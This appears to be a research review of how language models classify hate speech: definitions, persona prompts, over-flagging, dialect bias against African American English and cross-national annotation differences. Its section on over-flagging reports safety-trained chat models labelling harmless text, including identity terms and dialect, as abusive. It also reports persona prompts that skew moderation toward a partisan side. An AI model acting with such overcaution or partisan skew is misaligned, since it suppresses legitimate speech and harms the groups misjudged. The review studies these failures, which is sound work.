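*Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, a thesis (Santos, 2026), found that labels varied more when the prompt included a definition. Llama 3 8B classified 3,728 test sentences with no definition, with articles of Bulgarian law, and with a Reddit rule. Santos measured the variation by flattening the model's probabilities to correct for overconfidence, then drawing labels from them at random.

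However, Santos flattened the probabilities more for the prompts with definitions, which by itself makes labels drawn at random from them vary more. With equal flattening, the average uncertainty was similar for all three prompts. The amount of flattening also depended on the test set's labels, so an answer correct under Bulgarian law could count as a confident mistake.

### Using disagreement in an audit

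Disagreement between models is useful even when nobody knows the right labels. Suppose model A flags 120 of 1,000 posts and model B flags 80, with 60 posts flagged by both. They disagree on 80 posts. If each post has one correct label, one of the models must be wrong about each of those 80, so together they made at least 80 errors and one of them made at least 40:

*error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ share of posts on which A and B disagree*

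An auditor can start with the 80 posts on which the models disagree, sorting them by target group and having people read them. If most of them concern one group, the choice of model matters most for that group. The auditor also needs to check some of the 920 posts on which the models agree, because both models can make the same mistake. Models trained on similar text are likely to misjudge the same kinds of posts, apparently including ironic ones.

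### Models with more and less safety training

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive answers. Some open models, which their users often call "uncensored", have little of this training. One might expect them to be better at recognising hate speech because they are less trained to be cautious about it.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared models with more safety training to uncensored models on implicit and explicit hate speech, and had them answer in the role of people with different political views. The models with more safety training had a higher "strict accuracy" (69.0% against 64.1%) and were harder to influence with a political role.

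The size of the advantage is uncertain. A 2025 preprint by Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7% for the models with more safety training and the same 64.1% for the others, a gap of 14.6 points that shrank to 4.9 in the published version. A result that changes this much between versions probably depends heavily on the choice of models or on how the researchers scored the answers.

Even a stable gap wouldn't show that safety training improves classification, because two released models can also differ in size, training text and how well they follow instructions. Removing a model's safeguards often involves further training, which can damage other abilities. The published version therefore attributes the differences to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to safety training in isolation. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model in the same way except for the safety material,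 then give both the same posts. Casanova and colleagues similarly say they couldn't separate a lack of ability from deliberate caution, because all nine of their models had been trained to follow instructions.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that every model had serious trouble with irony, whether or not it had much safety training. Irony is difficult because the wording can suggest the opposite of what the writer means. In an invented post such as "Wonderful, another family of them on our street, just what we needed", the pleasant words make a hostile message seem harmless. Better prompts help only partly. Adding examples to the prompt corrected 45% of the errors in a supplementary test by Casanova and colleagues on irony and on telling opinion from fact.

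Accuracy also differed considerably between target groups. In *SubData* (2024), three open models classified hateful statements in left-wing and right-wing roles. Detection was generally highest for statements attacking Black people, while Qwen and Mistral detected far fewer of the attacks on white people.

### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that the models were systematically overconfident, so a moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers could miss errors. Casanova and colleagues found that average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, although accuracy was between 76% and 83%. The most confident errors were among the hardest to correct. Better prompts fixed 20.8% of errors made with more than 90% confidence, compared with 51.8% of those made with 60% to 70%.

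Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts*, also report overconfidence, but their figures look wrong. They use the Brier score:

*Brier score = the average of (probability given to "hateful" − correct answer)², where the correct answer is 1 for hateful texts and 0 for others*

DeepSeek V3 was right about 86.6% of the comments, but its published Brier score is 0.61 (lower is better). If it was at least 50% confident in each answer, the score couldn't have been worse than about 0.35. The calculation probably treated, for example, 95% confidence in "normal" as a 95% probability of "hateful". That would produce a score of about the published size, since 71% of the comments were normal.

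### What political roles change

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models moderated posts in politically extreme roles. A University of Queensland press release, *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), describes the experiment. Each model took the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire, in the roles of 200,000 invented people. The test places answers on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. For the main comparison, the researchers chose the 100 most extreme and consistent roles in each of the four corners. Three models then judged 10,000 text posts in all 400 roles, and three that can process images judged 458 memes.

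Overall accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.0% without a role and averaged 78.3% with one. But the kinds of error shifted. In authoritarian-right roles, it flagged 31.5% of the posts and caught 73.8% of the hateful ones. In libertarian-left roles, it flagged 36.7% and caught 83.5%. The published figures imply that, in every 1,000 posts, the libertarian-left roles caught about 21 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 31 more harmless ones, so their accuracy was only one point lower.

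Civelli and colleagues also used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. They compared left-wing and right-wing roles with an odds ratio:

*odds ratio = [share flagged in left roles ÷ share not flagged] ÷ [share flagged in right roles ÷ share not flagged]*

A value above 1 means the model flagged more in left-wing roles. The table shows four of the seven target groups for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

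| Target of the post | 8B: flagged in left / right roles | Odds ratio | 70B: flagged in left / right roles | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% / 48% | 2.14 | 70% / 51% | 2.19 |
| Communists | 65% / 43% | 2.47 | 69% / 55% | 1.78 |
| Right-wingers | 57% / 43% | 1.76 | 63% / 76% | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 51% / 41% | 1.54 | 56% / 68% | 0.59 |

In left-wing roles, the smaller Llama model flagged more posts regardless of the target, which amounts to a lower threshold. The larger Llama model and Qwen 2.5 32B flagged more attacks on whichever side their role belonged to. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at adopting a role and so also adopt its partisanship. This is plausible, but only the two Llama models allow a comparison of sizes within one family.

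Since all the posts were hateful, the test measures only how often a model fails to flag hateful posts. It can't show whether a model in a right-wing role would also flag fair criticism of Republicans. The press release obscures this limit when it describes the models as judging "criticism" of their own side more harshly.

A persona test shows which judgements a prompt can lead a model to make. This matters if a company writes a role into its moderation prompt or a user can insert one. The test doesn't show the model's default judgement. A model could follow left-wing and right-wing roles equally well and still lean to one side without a role. A model that resists every role, as the models with more safety training tended to do in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's comparison, may just be keeping to a skewed default. To measure the default, an auditor has to leave out the role and compare false positive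 and false negative rates between target groups. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), another test of political roles, similarly treats its hate speech results as evidence about thresholds rather than a complete fairness audit.

The choice of model may matter more than the role. Averaged over left-wing and right-wing roles, the Llama model in *SubData* detected 49.3% of the hateful statements, Mistral 35.9% and Qwen 19.9%. This 29-point spread is much wider than the 10 points between the corners for Llama 70B on the general hate speech posts.

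### Over-flagging after safety training

Models trained on human preferences tend to flag harmless text that superficially resembles unsafe text, according to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*. The article covers a survey by Google researchers, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), whose main evidence on labelling comes from Zhang (2025). In Zhang (2025), LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had preference training, labelled too many texts abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had learned to follow instructions from collections of example tasks, labelled too few.

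*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) had already found that LLaMA-2-Chat, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral were excessively sensitive to implicit hate, so the pattern in those models is fairly well established. Its cause is less clear, because Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2-Chat differ in much more than their preference training. The comparison between censored and uncensored models has the same weakness.

Newer models made the same kind of error when Nguyen and colleagues had five of them classify 4,299 social media comments as normal or anti-LGBTQIA+. The false negative rates below follow from the published accuracy and the number of comments in each class.

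| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 3% |
| o1-mini | 28% | 10% |

GPT-4o missed very few hateful comments but flagged about a quarter of the normal ones. "Gay" was the most common word in the comments that DeepSeek misclassified. This fits the idea that identity terms still act as markers in chat models, but the evidence is weak because "gay" must also be common in the comments DeepSeek classified correctly.

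These results are compatible with the very low scores that chat models gave to positive sentences in Fasching and Lelkes's experiment. A sentence like "All [group] are great people" doesn't resemble abuse unless the group's name is a slur. Real comments about gay people often contain swearing, arguments or quoted insults, so many normal comments look much more like hateful ones.

Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that open models still over-flag. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) found that Gemma 3 4B leaned strongly toward calling political tweets offensive, even when playing someone who downplays offence. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) had models, including Qwen3 and one from Mistral, label posts as normal, offensive or hateful. On average, every model chose more severe labels than the human annotators. The study suggests safety guardrails as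 a possible reason but, like the others, doesn't compare a model before and after safety training.

None of these tests of over-flagging included the leading commercial models of 2026. Ibrahim and Zaki's macro F1 for Claude Opus 5 on implicit hate doesn't show whether the model over-flags, because a model could reach the same score by flagging too much or too little.

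## African American English judged by language models

A text can show which community its writer comes from even if it contains no identity terms. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. In AAE, "she be drinking" means that she usually drinks, and "ain't nobody" is an ordinary double negative. Not all African Americans speak AAE, and other people use some of its features. A classifier can learn to treat these features as markers of abuse or anger.

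### Dialect in the training labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. Paid online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English, using a word-based model built from geolocated tweets and US census data. In the smaller collection, this probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" and close to zero with "hate speech". In the larger one, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive".

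They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the workers had judged not offensive, the classifier for the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Among tweets that the workers had judged not abusive, the classifier for the larger collection labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

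The problem did not show in overall accuracy, which on the smaller collection was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for the others (87.5%). For accuracy to be that high, the workers must have labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, so guessing "offensive" for almost any AAE tweet would usually have matched their label. The collection's creators had searched Twitter for words from a database of hate speech terms, which probably brought in many AAE tweets with reclaimed slurs and few without. The classifier therefore had few harmless AAE tweets to learn from, much as Jigsaw's early classifier had few harmless comments containing "gay".

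The bias also appeared in a general collection of tweets, where the same classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for the others. These tweets had no human labels, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that people are no more offensive on average in one dialect than in the other. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a similar 2019 study in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All five classifiers labelled AAE tweets abusive more often.

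Sap and colleagues also tested whether workers' labels depended on what they were told about a tweet's dialect or its writer's race. They had new workers judge 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers given no further information answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the likely dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the added information must have caused the change. The lower rates may not be the correct ones, because some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

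### Matched-guise probing

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice by playing recordings in two dialects and asking listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this "matched guise" method to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) with translations into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

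A program inserts each version into a sentence such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and records the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" or "rude" as the next word. It then compares the two versions:

*association of a word with AAE = the average, over all pairs, of log [ P(word | AAE version) ÷ P(word | SAE version) ]*

Suppose a model gives "rude" these invented probabilities:

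| Pair | After the AAE version | After the SAE version | Ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.75 | −0.29 |

The average log ratio is 0.27, so "rude" is typically about 1.3 times as probable after the AAE version. Positive values link the word to AAE, and negative values to SAE. A general preference for "rude" that doubled all six probabilities would leave the ratios unchanged, so the label prior cancels out. The method resembles swapping identity terms, but it changes grammar and spelling instead of the name of a group.

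Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly associated with African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also tended to match AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the defendant's only statement, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the AAE texts and 62.1% of the Standardized American English (SAE) texts. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% of cases with SAE texts.

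Newer models show the same direction of bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same 2,019 pairs on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. They measured the gap with Cohen's d:

*d = average difference between the SAE and AAE ratings ÷ standard deviation of those differences*

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the Standard American English (SAE) versions as more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69, but d was below 0.2 for determination. All three models also rated the African American English (AAE) versions as ruder and less polite on average, the result most closely related to content moderation. Showing both versions together widened most of the gaps, and DeepSeek's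 d values rose by an average of 52%. Moderation systems usually score posts one at a time, so the smaller gaps from separate ratings are more relevant to them.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from developers in several regions. Nine associated African American English with more negative adjectives in prompts about a neighbour, and all ten did so in prompts about a roommate. The bias in trait judgements therefore extends beyond American companies and beyond any one family of models.

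### Naming a group and implying it

Hofmann and colleagues also ran the adjective test with prompts that described people as Black or white and contained no dialect. GPT-4's five strongest associations with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The difference probably comes partly from training on human preferences. The older GPT-3 had no such training, and its top five adjectives for Black people had an average favourability of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2. For GPT-3.5, which had the training, the average was 1.05. With AAE texts, the two models' averages were similar, at −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had worked to remove open racism but hadn't looked for prejudice against a dialect.

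Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialect can make the bias worse. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini compared two versions side by side, labeling them AAE and SAE increased the gaps. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because Hofmann and colleagues replaced the dialect with the name of a group, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the dialect and added a label, which may draw more attention to it.

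Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested the contrast between stated and implied identity more broadly, using question answering instead of content classification. The model reads a short story about two people and is asked, for instance, which of them has trouble remembering things. The story doesn't contain this information, so the correct answer is "unknown". One version describes one person as old and the other as more youthful. The second only implies their ages, by giving Person A wrinkles and Person B smooth skin.

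The cues concern age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status. Dialect isn't among them, and the researchers dropped race because annotators didn't agree closely enough about what its cues implied. They scored bias on the open questions as follows:

*bias score = share of questions answered with a person × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)*

| Model | Correct "unknown" answers: identity stated | Identity implied | Bias score: identity stated | Identity implied |
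|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When the cues were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, the open models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time. The errors on the other cues therefore come from what those cues suggest about people, not from the unusual format.

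The closed models behaved very differently in the two conditions, although Vedula and colleagues describe their bias scores as nearly identical. With stated identities, GPT-5-mini named a person in about 11 of every 100 questions, and its score of 0.12 means that practically all of those answers fit the stereotype. With implied identities, it named a person in 58 of every 100, and roughly 34 of those answers fit the stereotype while 24 went against it. The number of stereotypical answers therefore tripled, even though the bias score fell slightly. Gemini's figures are harder to interpret, because a model that answers "unknown" 97% of the time can't have a score as high as 0.06 under the scoring formula.

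### Classification by newer models

A model can associate AAE with rudeness and still classify most AAE posts correctly, so trait tests are only indirect evidence about classification. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives more direct evidence from sentiment labels. Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE. Six open models classified all three versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral.

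The translation back into AAE serves as a check. If a model gives the original and the second AAE version the same label but the SAE version a different one, the dialect is a more likely cause than a change of meaning in translation. The main measure is:

*consistency = P(same label for the original and the SAE version | same label for both AAE versions)*

The first two columns of figures below are one minus the published agreement rates. The last column is an estimate, obtained by dividing the share of tweets with the same label in all three versions by the consistency measure.

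| Model | AAE and SAE labels differ | Still differ after the check | Labels of the two AAE versions differ (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 13% | 3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19% | 17% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 21% | 19% | 8% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 51% | 42% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 48% | 47% |

The two highest rates are the least informative. Llama changed its label almost as often between two AAE versions as between AAE and SAE, so most of its changes probably reflect general instability. Checking that both AAE versions get the same label doesn't solve this, because an unstable model will sometimes label them the same by chance. Gemma's results are better evidence of a dialect effect, since it changed its label about five times as often between AAE and SAE as between the two AAE versions.

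These figures don't show which dialect received the more negative labels. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, but the tweets they used weren't translations of each other. They compared emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many AAE features. GPT-4o mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in the AAE tweets as in the others, and it missed joy four times as often. SpanEmo, an older model trained to detect emotions, had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on AAE tweets and 25% on the rest. Adding examples or explanations to the language models' prompts barely changed their overall performance.

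*How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, a toxicity classifier trained on labelled comments, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The African American English tweets scored 1.8 times as high on average. The tweets weren't paired by content, so differences in subject or swearing may explain part of the gap.

Preference training could help preserve the bias. It often relies on a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score a chat model's possible answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on AAE texts than on SAE ones and often scored the AAE texts lower. They didn't test whether chat models trained with those scores classify posts differently.

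Dialect still affects the labels that models released in 2024 and 2025 assign to text. The evidence from comparing two dialect versions of the same text is strongest for sentiment. The evidence that African American English (AAE) gets more negative labels comes mostly from unpaired tweets and from ratings of qualities such as rudeness. A stronger test would give a current chat model the AAE and standard English versions of each post, ask whether each is toxic, and count how often it flags only the AAE version.

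### Differences in tone

Paired tests assume that both versions mean the same thing, but a translation can change the tone. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. AAE speakers understand the second sentence as non-toxic, so the 95% is an error. But the sentence is more informal, so a slightly lower politeness rating might be fair.

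Three native AAE speakers judged whether the translation had preserved the sentiment of 2,000 of the tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, and all three agreed on 90.9% of them. This generally supports the translations, but tone may still explain some of the changed labels, especially for tweets on the border between neutral and mildly positive or negative.

Hofmann and colleagues tested single features of African American English (AAE) in very short phrases, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", which leave little room for a difference in tone. They defined "stereotype strength" as how much more strongly a model associated AAE with the adjectives that Americans had applied to African Americans in a 1933 study than with other adjectives. All eight features they tested increased stereotype strength on average across the models.

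The prejudice is partly specific to AAE, but a general reaction to unusual text might account for as much as half of it. Random spelling and word errors in the SAE tweets produced a stereotype strength of 0.048, compared with 0.097 for real AAE. Some of the random errors resembled AAE features, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. In a separate set of stories, AAE scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006. All these checks used GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so the proportions could be quite different in current models.

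### Annotators who don't know the dialect

The 46.3% false positive rate that Sap and colleagues found for tweets in African American English may be too low, because it does not count any harmless tweets that both the annotators and the classifier labelled offensive.

Annotators' attitudes, as well as their knowledge, affect how they label text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises a 2022 study by Sap and others, in which annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would flag more harmless posts by Black users and miss more attacks on those users.

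Dorn and colleagues used only African American annotators who knew AAE to label the tweets with many AAE features. These annotators agreed with each other about anger more than the other annotators did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50). They also found more anger in the tweets overall, so annotators' reluctance to see anger can't explain why the models detected it in the wrong tweets.

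Swearing seems to be part of the reason. Labels from the models and from the annotators who didn't speak AAE depended more on features that involve profanity, such as "random-ass", than labels from the AAE speakers did. For anger, joy and disgust, the models also agreed more with the annotators who didn't speak the dialect. But only three annotators spoke AAE, and about a quarter of the AAE tweets had a label from just one of them.

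A paired test needs no reference labels if it only checks whether two versions of a text get the same label. But a model that calls both versions of a friendly joke hostile passes this test, and finding that error requires someone who understands the joke. Hiring more annotators who don't know the dialect would make the labels more stable without correcting the misunderstandings those annotators share. The same may be true of annotators who all come from one country.

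## Hate speech judged in several countries

A classifier that agrees with labels from Americans may agree less with people elsewhere, even if they speak the same language. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts, then compared the output of five language models with each country's labels.

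### Choosing the posts

Lee and colleagues' dataset, CREHate, takes 980 posts from SBIC, the mostly American collection that Hartmann and colleagues also used. To collect the other 600, they asked residents of the four other countries which groups people there often attack, and with what words. They then searched local Reddit forums and the YouTube channels of news organisations for those words and chose 150 posts per country.

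Two local people first judged 300 comments from each country. The researchers kept 50 that both called hateful, 50 that neither did and 50 on which they disagreed. The local judges had therefore disagreed on a third of the selected comments before anyone in another country read them.

Five people from each country then labelled every post, and the majority decided that country's label. They read the same definition of hate speech, which covers offensive discourse about inherent characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. But they also had instructions to judge from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see the post. CREHate therefore records local judgement by design, and it can't show how far the countries would differ if everyone tried only to apply the definition.

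### Agreement between and within countries

The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Labels from pairs of countries matched on an average of 78.8% of the posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK.

Much of this disagreement would appear between any two small panels. Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 labels, ignoring nationality, and compared their majority labels. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random groups disagreed on about 19% of the posts. Grouping people by country raises the average disagreement only to 21%. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26%, far more than chance would produce, while Australia and the UK disagreed less often than the random groups did.

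Countries with less similar cultural norms, as measured by a standard index, tended to agree less about hate speech (a correlation of −0.66 across the ten pairs). But the four most distant pairs all include Singapore, so this result depends heavily on one country.

To find out why labels differed between countries, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and judged the likely reason for each dispute. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by personal opinions on divisive topics such as politics, Covid-19 and social movements. Swearing and missing background information came next. These reasons are the researchers' informed guesses, since nobody asked the annotators.

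Some examples show how a marker can be explicit in one country and obscure in another. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled a post containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hateful, but the Singaporean and American panels didn't, perhaps because few of their members knew the word. Every panel except the South African one labelled a racist joke about Harlem as hateful. South Africans may be less likely to know Harlem as a historically Black neighborhood.

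### Scoring one model against several countries

Measuring whose judgement a model reproduces takes only one set of outputs. A researcher runs the classifier once and scores the same answers against each country's labels in turn. Here is an invented example with two countries and 1,000 posts:

| | Posts | Model matches country A | Model matches country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B gave the same label | 780 | 660 | 660 |
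| A and B gave different labels | 220 | 140 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 740 (74%) |

The whole gap comes from the disputed posts, because on the others the model is right or wrong for both countries at once:

*gap = (disputed posts where the model matches A − disputed posts where it matches B) ÷ all posts*

Here the gap is (140 − 80) ÷ 1,000, or 6 percentage points, even though the model's labels matched country A's on 64% of the disputed posts.

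The gap could also come from inconsistent labels. If a second panel in each country agreed with the first on 90% of posts in A but only 82% in B, no classifier could match B's labels very closely, and the 6-point gap might reflect noise. If agreement were 90% in both countries, noise would be a poor explanation. A cheaper check is to score the model only on posts where a country's own annotators were unanimous.

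The last step is to repeat the test with the country named in the prompt. Because there are only two possible labels, each label that changes either gains or loses a match with country B. If 50 labels gain a match and 20 lose one, the match rises from 74% to 77%. If 35 gain a match and 35 lose one, naming the country has changed the model's labels without bringing them closer overall to the judgement of its people.

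### Which labels the models matched

Lee and colleagues included the definition in a zero-shot prompt and averaged the results over ten versions of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of posts on which each model's label matched each country's.

| Model | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
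| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Orca 2 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| OPT | 69.3 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 64.1 |

GPT-4 matched the American labels best and the Singaporean labels worst, with a gap of 6 percentage points. The American and Singaporean labels differed on at most about 23% of the posts, so GPT-4 must have matched the American label on at least 63% of those posts.

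Disagreement among annotators doesn't seem to explain this gap. Lee and colleagues measured agreement within each country with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.46 in the United States, 0.35 in South Africa and 0.34 in Singapore. Lower agreement makes labels harder to match, but GPT-4 matched South Africa's labels 3 points better than Singapore's even though their alphas were almost equal. On posts where a country's annotators were unanimous, GPT-4 matched 95% of the American labels, 93% of the South African ones and 87% of the Singaporean ones.

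Recruitment is harder to rule out. The Singaporean annotators came from a platform that the researchers used nowhere else, and the American ones were experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Only 3% of the Americans were in their twenties, compared with 60% of the Singaporeans. (Age alone is an unlikely cause, since the South Africans were younger still.)

The other models don't generally lean toward American labels. GPT-3.5 matched Singapore's labels better than America's, and the scores for Orca 2 and Flan-T5 hardly varied by country. Lee and colleagues conclude that the GPT models favored the "core Anglosphere" of the US, the UK and Australia, but only GPT-4's results fit that description well.

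GPT-4 was also less accurate on the local posts than on those from SBIC. Part of the reason must be that, because of how they were selected, a third of the local posts were contentious. When only posts with unanimous labels were counted, GPT-4's accuracy gap shrank to between 0 and 4 points, depending on the country. GPT-3.5's gap stayed between 9 and 13 points, so unfamiliar material probably caused errors in the weaker model.

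Naming a country in the prompt never raised GPT-4's agreement with that country's labels. Some prompts asked whether a post was hateful in a particular country, such as Singapore, and others told GPT-4 to answer as someone from there. This changed 6.5% to 8% of its labels, but its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%.

Training on local labels worked better. Lee and colleagues trained several smaller models on posts from all five countries, with a tag showing which country each label came from. These models scored up to 8.2 points higher in macro F1 than versions trained on one country's labels, though a few scores were lower. They also had five times as many labels to learn from, which may account for some of the gain.

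### Volunteers from 87 countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,096 people from 87 countries for two tasks through LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves. In the hate speech task, 484 volunteers rated 300 texts from an existing dataset called Dynahate. The researchers averaged the ratings within each demographic group and correlated the averages with Dynahate's original labels and with the outputs of GPT-4 and three other classifiers.

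NLPositionality concluded that datasets and models align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Labels in Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, correlated at 0.70 with the ratings of native English speakers and at 0.46 with those of other volunteers. Dynahate's original annotators were mostly young, white, British and female, and its labels seem to reflect their backgrounds.

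The results for GPT-4 were mixed. Its correlation was higher with native speakers (0.42) than with others (0.36), but it was also higher with people from countries the researchers call Confucian (0.52) than with those from English-speaking countries (0.41).

Group size also distorts these comparisons. Native speakers supplied about 12 ratings per text and the others about 3, and an average of 12 ratings is steadier, which raises its correlation with anything related to it. A standard correction estimates this effect from the number of ratings per text (n) and the agreement between individual raters (α):

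*reliability of an average = n × α ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × α)*

*corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √reliability*

With the published alphas of 0.40 and 0.27, the reliabilities are 0.89 and 0.56. The corrected correlations with Dynahate's labels are 0.74 for native speakers and 0.62 for the others, so about half of the gap remains. The corrected correlations with GPT-4 are 0.45 and 0.48, so the gap disappears. The correction is rough, because non-native speakers come from many cultures and their low agreement may reflect real differences rather than noise. Still, it suggests that the bias was stronger in the dataset than in GPT-4.

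### Newer models and other languages

Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the five-country comparison on the leading models of 2026. Newer tests show that cultural leanings persist, but most don't measure hate speech labels. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a significant lean toward individualist values in GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. The lean was almost equally strong in GPT-5.4 and Claude, and weaker in Gemini.

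Models sometimes agree more with non-Western annotators than with Western ones. In a task about misinformation and related problems in English news, Llama 4 Maverick agreed more closely with native Farsi speakers than with Italian speakers, according to *Culturally Adaptive Explainable LLM Assessment for Multilingual Information Disorder* (2026).

The language of a text can matter as much as the reader's country. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 15 chat models 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages from 12 locations. The models gave evasive or softened replies in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones. The study measured how chatbots answer queries rather than how they label posts, but a model that is more cautious in Zulu might also flag more harmless Zulu posts.

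*SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides functional tests of hate speech detection, sets of examples that each check a particular ability, for Southeast Asian languages with little text to train on. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) has 17 models label 5,000 Bangla texts for hate speech while the prompt changes the annotator's stated identity, for example from female to male. It counts a changed label as evidence of bias and an unchanged one as a sign that the model is unbiased. But an unchanged label doesn't show that a model is unbiased, because a model that applied an American standard to every Bangla text would also give the same labels whatever the stated identity.

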